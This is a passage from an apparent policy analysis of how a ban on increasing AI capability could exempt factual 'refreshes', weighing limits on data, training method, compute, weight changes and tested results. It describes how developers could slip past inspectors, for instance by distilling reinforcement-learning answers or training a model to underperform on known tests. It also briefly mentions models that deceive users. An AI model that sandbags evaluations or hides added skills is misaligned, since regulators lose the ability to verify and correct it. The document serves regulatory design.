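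Checking a refresh requires access to its text, which the newer draft treaty would provide under supervision at the training site. But a refresh can contain millions of documents, with useful passages inside otherwise ordinary pages. The safest text would be short sentences that a program wrote from a public database of dated facts, because an inspector could check the database and the program. Such text may be hard to learn from, though, because it is close to the repeated, fixed wording from which O'Neill and colleagues' model learned poorly.

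### Limiting the training method

A rule about methods is easier to check than a rule about data, since the code for a training run is far shorter than the training text. The treaty's list of approved techniques is already a rule about methods. Inspectors would compare the code with the list before the run, and the developer would have to report any later change. A ban on reinforcement learning would also remove the method that developers most often use to improve reasoning.

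But next-token training on worked solutions also teaches skills. A developer could get around a rule about training methods by using reinforcement learning on a separate model, collecting that model's successful answers and training the released model to predict them. The released model would gain some of the same skill without any reinforcement learning of its own. Only a check of the training data would reveal this, so the ban also needs a rule about data.

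This exemption would also leave useful repairs banned. A developer who refreshes a base model has to repeat its post-training, which normally includes training on preferences or rewards. The rule would therefore encourage developers to train the finished model on raw text instead, which could make refreshed models less safe. An exception for training that only teaches refusals would help, but inspectors would then have to judge what each reward encourages.

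### Limiting the compute

Inspectors can enforce a limit on compute without judging what a fact is. They can estimate the total from the size of the model, the number of tokens and how long the chips ran, without reading the text or interpreting the weights. A compute limit also restricts every method, including those not yet invented. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they point out that no one can reliably predict a new model's capabilities before training it.

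That reason is weaker for a small update to a known model, because the regulator can test the old version thoroughly and then test the new one before anyone outside the company uses it. A limit on compute is still useful where the mere existence of a more capable model would be dangerous, because tests after training would come too late.

The main weakness of a compute limit is that a little training can greatly improve a model's skills. Ten passes over half a million tokens of worked solutions on a 400-billion-weight model would use about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one eight-hundredth of the treaty's lowest threshold. No limit that allowed an ordinary refresh would stop a run that small. A limit of 10²³ FLOP would also forbid a purely factual refresh of the same model on 100 billion tokens.

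A ban could limit a refresh to a fixed amount of compute or to a share of the compute used in the original training. The Commission prefers a share because training a larger model on the same new data takes more compute. With a limit of 1%, any model that originally trained on 15 trillion tokens could train on another 150 billion, whatever its size. But 1% for the 400-billion-weight model is 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what was used to train the 8-billion-weight model. A regulator who worries mainly about the most capable models would choose a fixed limit, because a share gives those models the largest allowance.

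Any such limit has to apply to the total since release. In the longer chain of updates by Li and colleagues, each monthly update used less than 3% as many tokens as the original training. Together, the updates passed a third of the original token count after 13 months and reached three times that count by the end. But a limit on the total would eventually end all refreshes of a model, however harmless they had been. That might be acceptable if a replacement model were allowed.

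The limit would also need to fall as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability drops by two-thirds each year. If refreshes improved as fast, a limit that was right in 2026 would be nine times too high by 2028. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July text of the act would let its regulator raise the threshold for frontier models but not lower it.

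### Limiting where the change can be

If a refresh may change only a separate store of facts, inspectors can check almost perfectly that the rest of the model is unchanged. At release, the developer computes a cryptographic hash of the frozen weights, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight does. After a refresh, the inspector computes the hash again and compares the two. The inspector doesn't need to understand the weights, but does need to confirm that the company's servers are running the file with the matching hash. Customers who use the model over the internet can't confirm this themselves.

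However, the fingerprint doesn't show what the store contains, and memory slots can hold procedures as well as facts. A stricter version would require every entry to be readable, as in the databases of Feldman and colleagues, so that inspectors could remove any that taught a method. Inspectors would face the same doubtful cases as under the data rule, but they would have shorter texts to judge and a clear record of what was added.

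The rule would forbid most refreshes today, because few released models have a separate store. Models with Engram tables don't clearly qualify, since the tables were trained along with the rest of the network and may do more than hold facts. The rule would also prevent a developer from removing an outdated fact from the frozen weights, where it could still override the new entry. The strongest reason to accept these drawbacks is that a developer can undo a bad refresh by restoring the old store, which brings back exactly the old model.

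### Limiting the measured result

Testing the refreshed model's capabilities fits the purpose of a ban on added capability most closely. A refresh would pass if the model can't do more than before, however the developer trained it and whether the documents contained facts or instructions. Developers could therefore use replay, repeat post-training and invent better methods. The SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, takes a related approach, since it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

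This exemption would allow any skill that is not on the list, and it would allow changes in disposition unless the law required tests for those too. It would also forbid some refreshes that add no skill. The draft wording puts the burden of proof on the developer, so one could fail because the test had too few questions. A model that scored higher on a biology exam because it had read the latest discoveries might also fail, even if it reasoned no better. Whether it should fail depends on whether knowledge of the subject is itself dangerous.

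An independent evaluator with access to both versions could do the checking. The cost would be moderate for short questions. Testing ten skills every month, with about 12,400 questions for each, would take about 1.5 million answers a year from each version. Far too few long tasks exist for such a test, so the exemption is hardest to apply to the abilities that worry regulators most.

Each refreshed model has to be compared with the model as first released, because small gains could accumulate if it were compared only with the previous refresh. The regulator should also choose the final test questions and keep them secret, because a developer who knew them could train the model to do worse on them. Advance plans like the medical ones would suit this exemption well. The regulator could approve the skills, margins and stopping rules once, then spend its time on refreshes that failed or departed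 from the plan.

The five conditions fail in different cases, so a law could require several together. For example, a refresh might qualify only if it excluded worked solutions outside the replayed text, stayed under a compute limit and passed the tests. A developer would then have to evade all three checks to add a skill unnoticed. But each added condition would block more refreshes that are harmless, and the combination would still allow a refresh to add dangerous facts in a subject that the tests didn't cover.

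### Frozen weights with retrieval

A stricter rule would ban all training after release and let models get new facts only from documents. This would avoid the hardest problem in the other designs, which is distinguishing factual changes to the weights from other changes. A single fingerprint would cover the whole model, and no refresh could cause forgetting or emergent misalignment through training. The draft treaty would already allow such updates without a report because they involve no training run.

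A model can gain abilities from documents even when its weights are frozen. In *NovelAPIBench*, documentation alone let a model solve most of the programming tasks it had failed without it. If the documents included worked examples of attacks on a particular system, a frozen model might carry out attacks it couldn't before. A rule about weights would therefore need an accompanying rule about documents for the most dangerous subjects. Inspectors could at least read the documents, have them removed, and test the model with and without them.

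A frozen model would also get worse at using the documents it found. In *SynthWorlds*, models did much worse at searching when the names were unfamiliar. A frozen model would never encounter so many unfamiliar names at once, but each year more of the people, products and laws it read about would be new to it. It would also keep recalling outdated facts, which sometimes override the information in the documents.

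The most serious objection to a frozen-weights rule is that developers couldn't train away a fault if a model turned out to help with weapons or deceive its users. They could withdraw the model, block certain requests or, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, restore an earlier version, but restoring an earlier version doesn't help if the fault was there from the start. The rule would therefore need an exception for urgent safety repairs, which would raise the same questions about what else the training had changed.

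### Leaving out any exemption

Opponents of any exemption can argue that companies profit from more capable models, so they have every reason to describe an improvement as a refresh, and they know far more about their training than any inspector. Each design above depends on a distinction that a determined developer could exploit, and a thousand worked solutions are easy to hide among billions of tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes capabilities accumulating over successive rounds of ordinary updates. If one more round could be catastrophic, having a slightly outdated model is a minor drawback, which retrieval reduces by supplying current information.

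That argument depends on what else the law restricts. If companies may still train new models, a ban on refreshes makes them retrain more often, which produces bigger jumps in capability instead of small ones that evaluators could track. Leaving out an exemption makes the most sense alongside a limit on new models, such as the treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP cap. But such a treaty could last for decades, and the models people were allowed to use would then be decades out of date.

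Supporters of an exemption can also point to harm from outdated knowledge. A model trained before a drug was withdrawn, a law changed or a security flaw patched can give bad advice to many people, and if it has no retrieval, a refresh is the only way to update it. They can add that average general scores moved very little in the best studies of web updates, which suggests that a refresh adds little capability compared with reinforcement learning or a larger model. But those studies used small models and mostly short questions, so they give little assurance about the systems a ban would target.

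Lawmakers could also avoid having to separate facts from skills by writing the ban more narrowly. Khanna's proposal appears to leave ordinary refreshes alone because it covers changes that models make to themselves. A law could also ban particular abilities, such as carrying out AI research without people, and apply the same tests to every new version, whether refreshed or retrained. Neither approach would stop a developer from making a model steadily more capable in ways the law did not name.
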